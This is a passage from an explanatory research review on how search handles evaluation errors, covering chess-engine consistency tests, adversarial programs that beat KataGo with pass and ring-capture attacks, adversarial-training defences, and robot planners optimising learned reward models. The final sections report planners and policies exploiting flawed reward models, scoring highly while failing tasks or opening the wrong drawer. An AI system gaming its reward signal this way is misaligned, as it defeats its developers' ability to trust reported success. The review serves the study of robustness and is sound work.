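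None of these studies of solved positions included a hand-written evaluation. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) included one in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, but they measured consistency instead of correctness. They compared an engine's scores for pairs of chess positions that should have the same value. At least one score must be wrong if the two differ widely, but both could still be wrong in the same way if they agree.

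Their tests checked whether an engine's score stayed consistent after turning or reflecting a board without pawns, swapping the two colours, playing the only legal move, or playing the engine's recommended move. Leela, searching 400 positions and scoring from −1 to +1, was usually consistent. Turning or reflecting the board changed its score by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases, and playing its recommended move did so in 0.03%. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but the estimate fell to zero after the rook move it recommended.

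More search made Leela more consistent. Its recommended move changed the score by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of the positions tested when Leela searched one position, 0.2% when it searched 400 and 0.03% when it searched 3,200. But the remaining failures were easier to find deliberately than at random. When Leela searched 1,600 positions, a program that gradually altered boards to make the scores disagree found differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards it tried, compared with 0.05% of random boards.

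Fluri and colleagues also ran Stockfish 15.1 with NNUE and with its hand-written formula. To match Leela's playing strength, Stockfish had to search about 81,000 positions with NNUE and 4.1 million with the formula. They then ran Stockfish with the formula again, searching 81,000 positions. The table shows how often the two scores differed by more than 0.25.

| Test | NNUE, 81,000 | Formula, 81,000 | Formula, 4.1 million |
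|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 3.6% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Only legal move played | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Recommended move played | 5.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Colours swapped | 4.7% | 4.5% | 1.4% |

At equal playing strength, the formula was more consistent on every test, but it used about 50 times as much search. With the same amount of search, it was much less consistent on two tests and slightly more consistent on the other two. For differences above 0.5, it was less consistent on all four. Fluri and colleagues took this as slight evidence that the amount of search mattered more than the quality of the evaluation.

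The formula's inconsistencies fell by a factor of about 3 to 10 as its search grew. The experiments did not include a fourth run, NNUE with 4.1 million positions, so we can't tell whether NNUE's inconsistencies would have fallen faster or slower.

The tablebase studies also don't show how search affects a hand-written formula. Search might create fewer new mistakes with a formula than with Leela's network, or it might leave more of the old ones uncorrected. Sadmine and colleagues used Stockfish 15.1, which still let users switch between hand-written and learned evaluation, so they could have tested both in the same engine, on the same tablebase positions and at several search budgets. The test would need endgames for which the formula had no special rules, since programmers often wrote exact knowledge of the simplest endings into their engines.

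## Why did superhuman Go programs lose to weak adversaries?

The endgame studies counted mistakes over large sets of positions, but no opponent was trying to steer the engines towards positions they misjudged. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, built a program, which they call an adversary, to do this to KataGo. The adversary loses to people who have just learned Go, but it won most of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

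### Liberties, eyes and passing

A group's liberties are the empty points that an opponent must fill to capture it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. If two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, they are in a race, and the group that runs out of liberties first is lost. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

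### Training an opponent to beat one program

David Wu released KataGo in 2019. It learns and searches much like AlphaZero, using a network with policy and value outputs. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network alone plays like a weak professional. With more than 128 visits per move, KataGo is stronger than any human, and with 512 it would be more than 600 Elo above the top-ranked player.

KataGo's network stayed frozen throughout the attack. The adversary could feed any position into the network and read the outputs, but it had no access to the weights. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

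The adversary was trained much like AlphaZero, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own turns. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it drew a move from KataGo's policy, where AlphaZero would look for the best reply.

This change lets the search find traps that only a particular opponent would fall into. Suppose a move wins if KataGo answers wrongly and loses if it answers correctly. An ordinary search would find the correct answer and reject the move. But if KataGo's policy gives the correct answer a probability of only 5%, the adversary's search values the move at 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.90, close to a certain win.

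The adversary's network started from random weights and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo first and switched to a stronger version whenever the adversary won often enough. Once it was also winning often enough against the newest network, they let KataGo search with 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072.

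Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary's network was also much smaller than KataGo's and needed about a fiftieth of the computation to evaluate a position.

### A mistake that a little search corrects

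The first successful adversary needed only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It claimed one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, and scattered a few weak stones there. KataGo could have captured most of them easily, but it passed. The adversary then ended the game by passing too.

Two human players would have agreed that the adversary's weak stones were dead and that KataGo had won. But Wang and colleagues used a standard set of computer rules, which KataGo had also seen in training. Under these rules the weak stones stayed on the board, and the empty area around them counted for neither player because it touched both colours, so the adversary won with the points from its corner. After its last move before passing, KataGo's network predicted a win by 134 points on average, although KataGo was one pass away from losing by 86.

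This pass attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, the attack won 88%, but only when the adversary ran a full copy of KataGo's search to predict each reply. Its win rate dropped to 8% at 16 visits, and it no longer worked at 32.

The pass attack fails so quickly because the trap is only two half-moves deep. Once the search tries a pass by KataGo and then one by the adversary, it reaches a finished game, and the exact score replaces the network's estimate. Search corrects a chess evaluation in the same way when it finds the recapture in a queen exchange.

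### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary against this version. It discovered the cyclic attack, which also works without the added rule. They describe one game in detail, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move:

1. The adversary opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90%.
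2. At move 20, the adversary starts to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones are dead. Elsewhere it plays near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.
3. From move 74, the adversary uses the apparently dead stones to help surround KataGo's stones in that area. Over more than 100 moves, it leads KataGo into forming a ring, with white stones both inside and outside.
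4. At move 189, the adversary closes the trap. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move, one that a person who had played for only a few months might have found.
5. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no way back.

In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game. It often drops sharply only one move before the capture, by which time the ring may have been impossible to save for several moves. The adversary's estimate is less extreme and changes more gradually.

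Whether the attack wins or loses, the margin is huge. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists eight games in which KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. The adversary won six, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives away most of the board to set up the ring, so it has almost nothing left if the capture fails.

### How much did search help?

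The table shows how the adversary, with 600 visits per move, performed against KataGo without the added passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, so these results don't show search amplifying errors. But KataGo still lost most of its games after its search budget was raised about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

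The figures for the two largest budgets are rough. With only 50 games, the 95% interval around the 72% win rate runs from about 58% to 84%, so chance could explain the drop from 82% to 72%, but not the drop from 97%. KataGo also ran on up to 1,024 parallel threads in these games, which makes each visit slightly less useful.

Some of KataGo's extra wins came from the adversary's mistakes. The adversary predicted KataGo's replies from the policy alone, and these predictions became less accurate as KataGo searched more. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits, but in five of those it had reached a winning position and then blundered. KataGo therefore fell into a lost position in at least 46 games (92%), although it lost only 41.

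A Go expert on the team tested KataGo's judgement more directly, using ten positions that were each its last chance to win a game it had lost with 1,600 visits. When KataGo searched these positions again, it found a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. In one position, though, it chose a winning move with 50,000 visits but an inconclusive one with 100,000.

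Those ten positions came from games against an earlier adversary, which had trained against opponents using at most 256 visits. The final adversary's traps were much harder to detect. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games it won against KataGo playing with 1 million visits. Given 1 billion visits to find a winning move, KataGo chose a losing move in all five positions.

### Why the search missed the capture

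As KataGo searched more during training, the adversary learned attacks that KataGo had to detect further in advance. About 40% of the way through training, the adversary used an attack in which KataGo could usually save its stones until just before the capture. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. By the end of training, KataGo had to respond earlier. In a sample of 25 wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins by the earlier adversary at a much lower search budget.

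Eight moves is not very deep for a program that searches millions of positions, so depth can't be the whole explanation. The network also misjudges most of the positions between the last chance to save the ring and its capture. If a line of search stops anywhere in between, the network evaluates the position as winning for KataGo whether or not KataGo has defended the ring, so the search doesn't favor the move that saves it. Rybka's search failed in a similar way when its evaluation function overvalued rooks at every leaf in a blocked position.

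The search could still find the danger by following a line to the capture, but the move probabilities probably lead it elsewhere. When all moves seem equally good, the selection formula given earlier divides visits roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Suppose the adversary needs four exact moves to capture the ring, and KataGo's policy gives each of them 5% because attacking a group that seems safe looks pointless. Only about one visit in 160,000 will follow the whole sequence. If the policy gives each move 1%, only about one in 100 million will.

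The real probabilities differ from position to position, but this illustration shows how a very large search can miss an eight-move trap. Even after the search finds the capture once, it has to return to it often enough to lower the average value of the losing move, and then find the saving move, to which the policy may also assign a low probability.

### Why the network trusts rings

Wu gave a possible explanation in the discussion below *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so its layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points on the board. To count the liberties of a long group, it could learn to pass a running total from stone to stone, with each stone adding its own liberties. This works for a line or a branching group, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round, so that the network counts the same liberties again.

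For example, suppose KataGo's ring has six liberties and the white group inside it has eight, so the ring is losing the race. If the network counts each of the ring's liberties twice, it gets twelve and evaluates the ring as winning.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right, though perhaps not in its details. A later comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggested that researchers look at eyes instead of liberties. If the network counts one eye twice, the group appears to have two, and a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it. That would explain why KataGo's evaluation is so confident.

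Experiments support the idea that the ring itself causes the error. Wu found that the misjudgement disappears when an edit to the position breaks the ring, even if the stones inside are still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which completed or broke a ring but barely affected the real state of the game, and found that the network's evaluation changed dramatically. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few of the 256 channels of one layer. These experiments don't show whether the network miscounts liberties, eyes or something else.

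A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn, and self-play did little to train the network to do it. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. When they do occur, self-play usually doesn't reveal the error, because both players use the same network. The player who could capture the ring also rates it as safe and has little reason to attack it. AlphaZero's value errors in small solved games persisted for a similar reason.

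The rarity of these positions in KataGo's training explains the losses better than a basic inability to learn them. The adversary in the pass attack had a much smaller network than KataGo, but it had trained on many games of this kind. One move before the end, it estimated its own chance of winning at 98.6%, almost exactly its true win rate, while KataGo's network put KataGo's chance above 99.5%. KataGo's judgement of rings also improved after Wu added more of them to its training. People have trouble with some ring shapes too, as Wu says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, but they usually need only a few examples to learn them.

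### Other programs and human attackers

Two other superhuman programs that learned from self-play shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. A member of the team calculated that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank among the best 250 in the world.

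Wu also tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and all three badly misjudged rings. The low win rates therefore probably reflect how closely the adversary had adapted to KataGo. An adversary trained against one of the other programs would probably do better against it.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine first set up a small group for the program to surround, then enclosed the surrounding ring, making sure the capture was certain before the program defended. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games this way against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the online Go server KGS. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the attack against several leading programs.

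The adversary is a very weak player. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. It then played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The comparison is slightly unfair to the adversary, because it predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's. Still, it loses to beginners, so it clearly beats KataGo by exploiting a specific fault.

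In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 without such an exploit. He had a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, Shin had five hours for the deciding game while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Shin avoided complicated fights, built up territory and won by 11.5 points. Pelrine, a far weaker player, had used the cyclic attack to beat a version of KataGo that started with nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

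### Would a hand-written evaluation have the same fault?

No hand-written Go program is strong enough for the same experiment. GNU Go, a well-known program from before neural-network Go programs, plays at about 10 or 11 kyu. A copy of AlphaZero with just 800 visits per move is about 2,100 Elo stronger. Since any strong program can beat GNU Go with ordinary moves, a successful attack on it would reveal little about how dangerous its rarer faults are.

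A hand-written evaluation could easily avoid this error. A routine that counts liberties normally marks each point after counting it, so it gives the right answer for a ring. KataGo's rules code has to count liberties correctly, or it would not remove the ring when the last liberty disappears. Wu notes that programmers make the same mistake as the network if they forget to mark the points, but they can correct the code directly.

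But counting liberties correctly would not be enough. Hand-written formulas were poor at judging which groups would survive, so a program that used them would probably make fewer errors about rings but many more about ordinary groups.

KataGo's fault was much harder to discover than Rybka's, which a person could learn from a few games. Go players had studied with KataGo for about three years, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited rings against it before their adversary did. Developers are therefore less likely to find such an error in time to fix it, although opponents are also less likely to find it by chance.

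The two faults had much the same effect during a game. Each affected nearly every position that the search compared, so looking at more positions gave the program little new information. The comparison is indirect, since the games were different and the programs differed greatly in strength, but it suggests that how far an error extends through the search tree matters more to the outcome than whether a person or a training process introduced it.

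## Can training remove the errors that Go adversaries exploit?

KataGo's training data contained very few endangered rings, so the obvious repair was to add more of them. Wu began doing this in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested his repair and two others. They wanted a Go program that avoids blunders an ordinary human player would avoid, and that an attacker could beat only with a great deal of computation. Each defence stopped the attacks it had trained on but lost to a new adversary.

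### Adding rings to KataGo's training

At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-made positions based on the original cyclic attack. Online players kept finding other kinds of ring, and Wu added positions based on those too, raising the share to a few tenths of a percent. This training worked well against the original attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that by May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94% of 2,000 games even without search.

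The attackers responded by fine-tuning the old adversary, or training it further, against the repaired network. It soon won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. The strongest network of December 2023 had received more than three times as much training on rings, but a different fine-tuned adversary won 65% of games against it at the same number of visits. This adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's extra training had removed many of the other options.

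In February 2024 Wu added positions from the new attack to the training data, and by May the attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Fine-tuning this adversary took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network. Including the earlier training that the adversary inherited, the figure is 9%. The adversary was still improving when training stopped.

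The December network lost only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, partly because the adversary it faced was weaker than the later one with the larger ring. The later adversary won 35% of games against the December network, despite having trained only against the May network. The 27% figure therefore doesn't mean that the December network was much safer than its successor.

People could still use these attacks too. Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo with the original attack, needed more than 20 attempts to copy the narrower one against the December network at 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how Pelrine succeeded by making the decisive threat look like an ordinary, valuable capture elsewhere. The attack with the larger ring was much easier to copy, and Pelrine won on the third attempt against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

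### A gift of two stones

Tseng and colleagues found a second attack on the December 2023 network that did not involve rings. They started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, so training could more easily find a different one. The new adversary won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, although the network needs only about 64 to play better than any human.

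The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. It works as follows:

1. The adversary sets up a group inside KataGo's territory that will die unless it gets a second eye.
2. KataGo has a stone beside this group and, for no good reason, adds another, so that the adversary can capture both.
3. The adversary captures the two stones with a single move.
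4. KataGo would normally take back the capturing stone, but doing so would restore the position from before its gift, so superko forbids it.
5. The adversary completes the second eye, and the dead group comes back to life.

In one game on the project's website, KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98% by move 24. Its first gift, at move 206, did no harm. A gift at move 344 revived one dead group, and KataGo lost the game because of another at move 366.

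KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but its predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. Although superko matters here, the network seems to have learned to ignore it, likely because the rule almost never affects who wins and similar shapes are harmless in ordinary games.

The mistake is only two or three moves deep, and the attack's win rate falls steeply once KataGo searches more than about 1,000 visits. The trap works only if KataGo searches the gift enough to rate it highly but not enough to find the consequences. Pelrine managed this when KataGo had one visit per move, but failed at 256 and 512. Training also removed the fault. After Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

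### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to wait for people to find new attacks, but Tseng and colleagues automated the search, starting from the 2022 network that had lost to the original adversary. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until its results levelled off, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than Wu had used. The final network was about 100 Elo weaker than the 2022 network in ordinary play, but still superhuman.

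KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained on, and it kept its defences against earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries played Go very badly. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to defend against known attacks took 282 V100 days, while training adversaries to find new ones took 5,114.

The ninth adversary trained against the final network, which received no further training. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, usually by building a small diamond of four stones inside the ring. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never played. The two defences used different training games but did not correct some of the same faults.

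A person can answer all these rings the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring itself. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could do this almost every time. KataGo seems to have learned how to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. There are many kinds, because a ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and the ring and the groups around it can have any number of liberties. Nine rounds did not come close to producing a complete defence, though Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still do so.

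They also trained two adversaries from outside the nine rounds against the final network. One leaves many stones "in atari", meaning KataGo could capture them on its next move, while leading KataGo to form a ring that contains bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one side of the gap, the player can connect on the other. Finally, the adversary threatens to cut one of these joints. KataGo protects it, which fills the ring's last liberty, and loses the whole ring on the next move. This atari attack won 81% of games at 512 visits. The other adversary, which passes for its first few moves and then plays a more conventional cyclic attack, won 91%.

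### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu attributed the success of the cyclic attack to the way convolutional networks pass information between neighbouring points. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go by self-play. They estimate that it matched the best human players with 32,768 visits per move. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

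The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer network at 512 visits without further training. After fine-tuning, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. It also often beat a convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues had trained by similar methods for comparison, so the fault it exploited was not peculiar to transformers.

One position on an 11 × 11 board shows how specific the error is. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced White's chance to 1.7%. In the original position, increasing the search to 2,048 visits reduced it to 6.5%.

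The experiment shows that the fault does not require a convolutional network. Wu may still be right about how KataGo's own network fails, since a transformer might learn a similar shortcut or make a different mistake about the same shapes. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, which rarely produces rings and gives neither player a reason to attack them. As self-play made the transformer stronger at ordinary Go, it also became easier for the original adversary to beat.

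### Which faults yield to search?

The table gives the new adversaries' win rates at different search budgets for the defended program. The adversaries always used 600 visits per move. A dash means Tseng and colleagues give no exact figure.

| Defended network | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | – | 65% | 27% |
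| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Stalling | 91% | 5% | – |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, fine-tuned | – | – | 78% |

More search helped the defender against every attack tested at two search budgets, so there is no sign that search made the errors worse. The benefit varied greatly, however. Eight times as much search cut the atari attack's wins per loss from 4.3 to 0.04, while sixteen times as much cut the ninth adversary's only from 1.4 to 0.7.

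That comparison is fairly well controlled, because both adversaries played the same network and neither had trained against it at more than 512 visits. But the ninth adversary had about five times as much training in total, which may have helped it find a fault that deeper search does not correct.

KataGo has to look further ahead to detect some attacks than others, which explains part of the difference. In the atari attack, the fatal move comes immediately before the capture, so even a short search can reveal it. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game in which the ninth adversary's ring could not be saved at move 193 but stayed on the board until move 231. The stalling attack fits this explanation less well. In the example on the same page, the ring was lost more than 100 moves before its capture, although the adversary could have captured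 it sooner. Tseng and colleagues were surprised that this attack failed at high budgets.

The gift, atari and stalling adversaries still won between 55% and 91% of games with only 64 visits of their own, so searching slightly more than KataGo does not fully explain the adversaries' wins at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also measured how much extra search each defended network needed to beat a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. Each network needed more extra search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its copy, even though those adversaries play Go very badly by normal standards. Search therefore corrected the remaining errors about rings less effectively than it improved ordinary play.

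Defensive training also let KataGo's network detect some dangers that previously took a longer search to find. In the ninth round, its win rate against the adversary it was training on rose from 49% to 74% with 8 visits, and stayed at about 97% with 300 visits.

### What the passing rule fixed

Wang and colleagues stopped the pass attack with a hard-coded rule, which left the network unchanged. The rule needs no training examples and works even without search. An adversary gains nothing by finding another position in which the network wrongly favors passing, because the rule blocks the pass.

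The rule fixed the pass attack, though not the errors involving rings, and it was a more complete repair than any of the three defences achieved. But the pass attack was much easier to fix, because the fault involved one move, a programmer could say when that move should be illegal, and even a small search exposed the fault.

Tseng and colleagues did not try a hand-written rule for rings, so their results can't show whether one would work. A correct count of liberties would not be enough, because KataGo often has to act many moves before the liberties run out.

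Hand-written rules can also create weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. White receives extra points in Go for moving second, so if the stalling adversary plays Black and passes on its first move, White can win immediately by passing too. A default setting in KataGo prevents White from doing this. With the setting off, the stalling attack fails when the adversary plays Black, though Tseng and colleagues expect that training with it off would have produced a different cyclic attack.

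Their training program had a similar loophole. To save time, it stopped games after 900 moves and scored the board as it stood. The adversary that later discovered the gift attack learned to prolong games to this limit with repeated captures. A position that it would eventually lose might then count as a win. At one stage, 59% of games ended this way. The researchers began counting these games as losses, which reduced the share to 22%, and a heavier penalty brought it to zero. The scoring rule was hand-written, so the researchers could see what was wrong and correct it by changing a few numbers.

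### Mixed networks and KataGo's move to transformers

A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers may do better than either type alone. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ResTNet, which alternates between the two. The paper compared a ResTNet of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks to a network of ten convolutional blocks.

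Both networks learned from a million games between strong human players. Ju and colleagues first tested how well the networks predicted the final owner of each point in 24 games in which the original adversary had attacked a ring. Predictions ranged from −1 for White to +1 for Black. ResTNet cut the mean squared error from 2.58 to 1.07, a large improvement, but predicting 0 everywhere would have given an error of 1.

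The original adversary then played on from positions that already contained a ring, taken from the same 24 games. Over 720 games per network, it succeeded in 70.4% against the convolutional network and 23.9% against ResTNet. ResTNet was also stronger in ordinary play, winning 60.9% of games against a set of older KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet, so the lower success rate doesn't show that ResTNet would withstand an attack designed for it. Wu's first repair also did very well against the original adversary, but a fine-tuned one later beat it. Ju and colleagues also give only one success rate for each network, so their results don't show whether more search would remove the remaining errors.

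The convolutional network learned from human games instead of self-play, but it still lost most of the games that started with a ring. Both kinds of training probably provide too few examples of endangered rings, which are rare in human games too. This evidence is limited because the network was far weaker than KataGo and may have lost some games for reasons unrelated to the ring.

KataGo moved to transformers in 2026. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July, was the first official version to support them, and the developers described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. According to the update log on KataGo's training site, the first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August. On 15 September the developers reported that the run was going well but a problem with the training was probably holding the networks back.

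There is no known published test of these networks against cyclic attacks. They may handle rings better than Tseng and colleagues' transformer, which was trained with only a small fraction of KataGo's computation and none of Wu's special positions. Good results against the old adversaries would prove little, so a proper test would train a new adversary against the 2026 networks and measure its win rate at several search budgets.

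## What happens when a robot planner searches against a learned reward?

KataGo lost games because it misjudged rings, and those games gave its developers new training data. A robot that plans against a reward model may get no such correction, because it can fail at its task while its score stays high. To measure how much harm this does, Bakshi and Bose kept the planner and physics simulator the same and changed only the function that rates the planner's options. They used either a reward model trained on preference labels or the true reward built into the benchmark.

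### From scores to an action

Their planner uses a sampling method called model predictive path integral control. It starts from a copied policy, a network that has learned to imitate recorded behaviour, and repeats these steps throughout a run:

1. The copied policy supplies a plan for the next 20 time steps.
2. The planner makes 256 versions of that plan by adding random noise to the actions.
3. The simulator predicts where each version leads, and the scorer adds up its reward over the 20 steps.
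4. The planner weights each version in proportion to exp(score/λ), where λ is the temperature.
5. It averages the versions using these weights, carries out the first action of the average, and plans again from the new state.

The temperature sets how strongly the scores affect the action. If three plans score 0, 1 and 2, a temperature of 3 gives them weights of 23%, 32% and 45%. A temperature of 0.01 gives practically all the weight to the top plan. Bakshi and Bose call these two settings gentle and hard search. The planner examines 256 versions at both settings, so harder search here means only that it follows the scores more strictly.

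Each learned scorer was a small neural network, fitted to labelled pairs of short recordings with the Bradley–Terry formula. When the judge couldn't tell which recording was better, the training target gave each a 50% chance. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and Hopper, the one-legged robot, each had 2,000 crowd-sourced labels. A program imitating an imperfect judge labelled the pairs for a robot arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window, and it agreed with the true ranking on 86% to 88% of them. Bakshi and Bose also judged several hundred pairs themselves, watching the two recordings side by side in random order.

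### What harder search did to the true return

The table shows the average true return per run and, for the arm, the number of successful runs in brackets. Returns for different tasks are not comparable.

| Task and labels | Copied policy alone | Learned reward, gentle | Learned reward, hard | True reward, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
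| Drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 (10 of 10) | 707 (18 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 (10 of 10) | 851 (20 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
| Plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 (10 of 10) | 950 (20 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |

The contrast is clearest in HalfCheetah, where harder search raised the return from 884 to 980 with the true reward but lowered it from 480 to 262 with the learned reward. Only the reward differed, so errors in the learned reward must account for the drop.

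The drawer results are more extreme. With 300 human labels, the planner opened the drawer in every run under gentle search, but never at a temperature of 0.1 or below. In one recorded run, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 cm short of the handle. With simulated labels, the arm sometimes lifted its hand into a part of the workspace that the labelled recordings didn't cover, where the scorer gave high scores.

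The planner starts by adding noise to a good plan, which lowered the true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations on most tasks. It then chooses among the noisy versions, but with the learned scorers this selection recovered only part of the loss. On the window task, the noise lowered the return by just 0.33 standard deviations and selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. Hard search therefore helped there with every number of labels, raising the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392.

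Hopper is a different kind of exception. Because of the 20-step limit described earlier, hard search lowered the return even when the planner used the true reward. At the hard setting, the results with the true reward and the reward model differed by 40 points, which is within the margin of error, so the experiment provides little evidence that the reward model did harm there.

More labels helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 simulated labels, harder search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but lowered the plate return from 977 to 319. Harder search also caused problems in two variations of the set-up. With a scorer that worked from camera images, the planner opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs under hard search. When a learned model replaced the simulator, harder search still lowered the return.

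### Why a good test score gave no warning

Developers usually check a reward model on labelled pairs kept out of training. The drawer scorer trained on 500 labels passed this check, ranking 88% of the held-out pairs correctly. Bakshi and Bose then compared its scores with the true returns of the planner's 256 proposals. The correlation was 0.07, so the scorer ranked the proposals little better than chance.

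The two tests require different distinctions. The labelled recordings came from runs with noise levels ranging from none to very high, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. The proposals are all variations on one plan from one starting state, and a scorer that can tell a clean run from a clumsy one may be unable to tell which of two slightly different reaches will catch the handle. The check on labelled data can also underestimate how well a scorer will do on the proposals. For Hopper, the scorer's step-by-step correlation with the true reward was only 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

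The scorer trained on human labels had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%, but was the worst one to plan with. The judge had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out those 55 and put the rest in their true order, it never opened the drawer. Leaving out 55 random pairs instead did no such damage. The planner mostly has to choose between similar plans, so the pairs that were hardest to judge mattered most.

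Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a similar blind spot in Robometer, a large reward model that rates robot behaviour from camera images. They used it to train a policy rather than to plan. The robot had to open the middle drawer of three, and the model scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, that figure was only 54%. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures achieved little and were easy to recognise.

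Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points, which a developer watching only the success rate would have missed. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. On a real robot arm, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% for policies trained on the completion signal.

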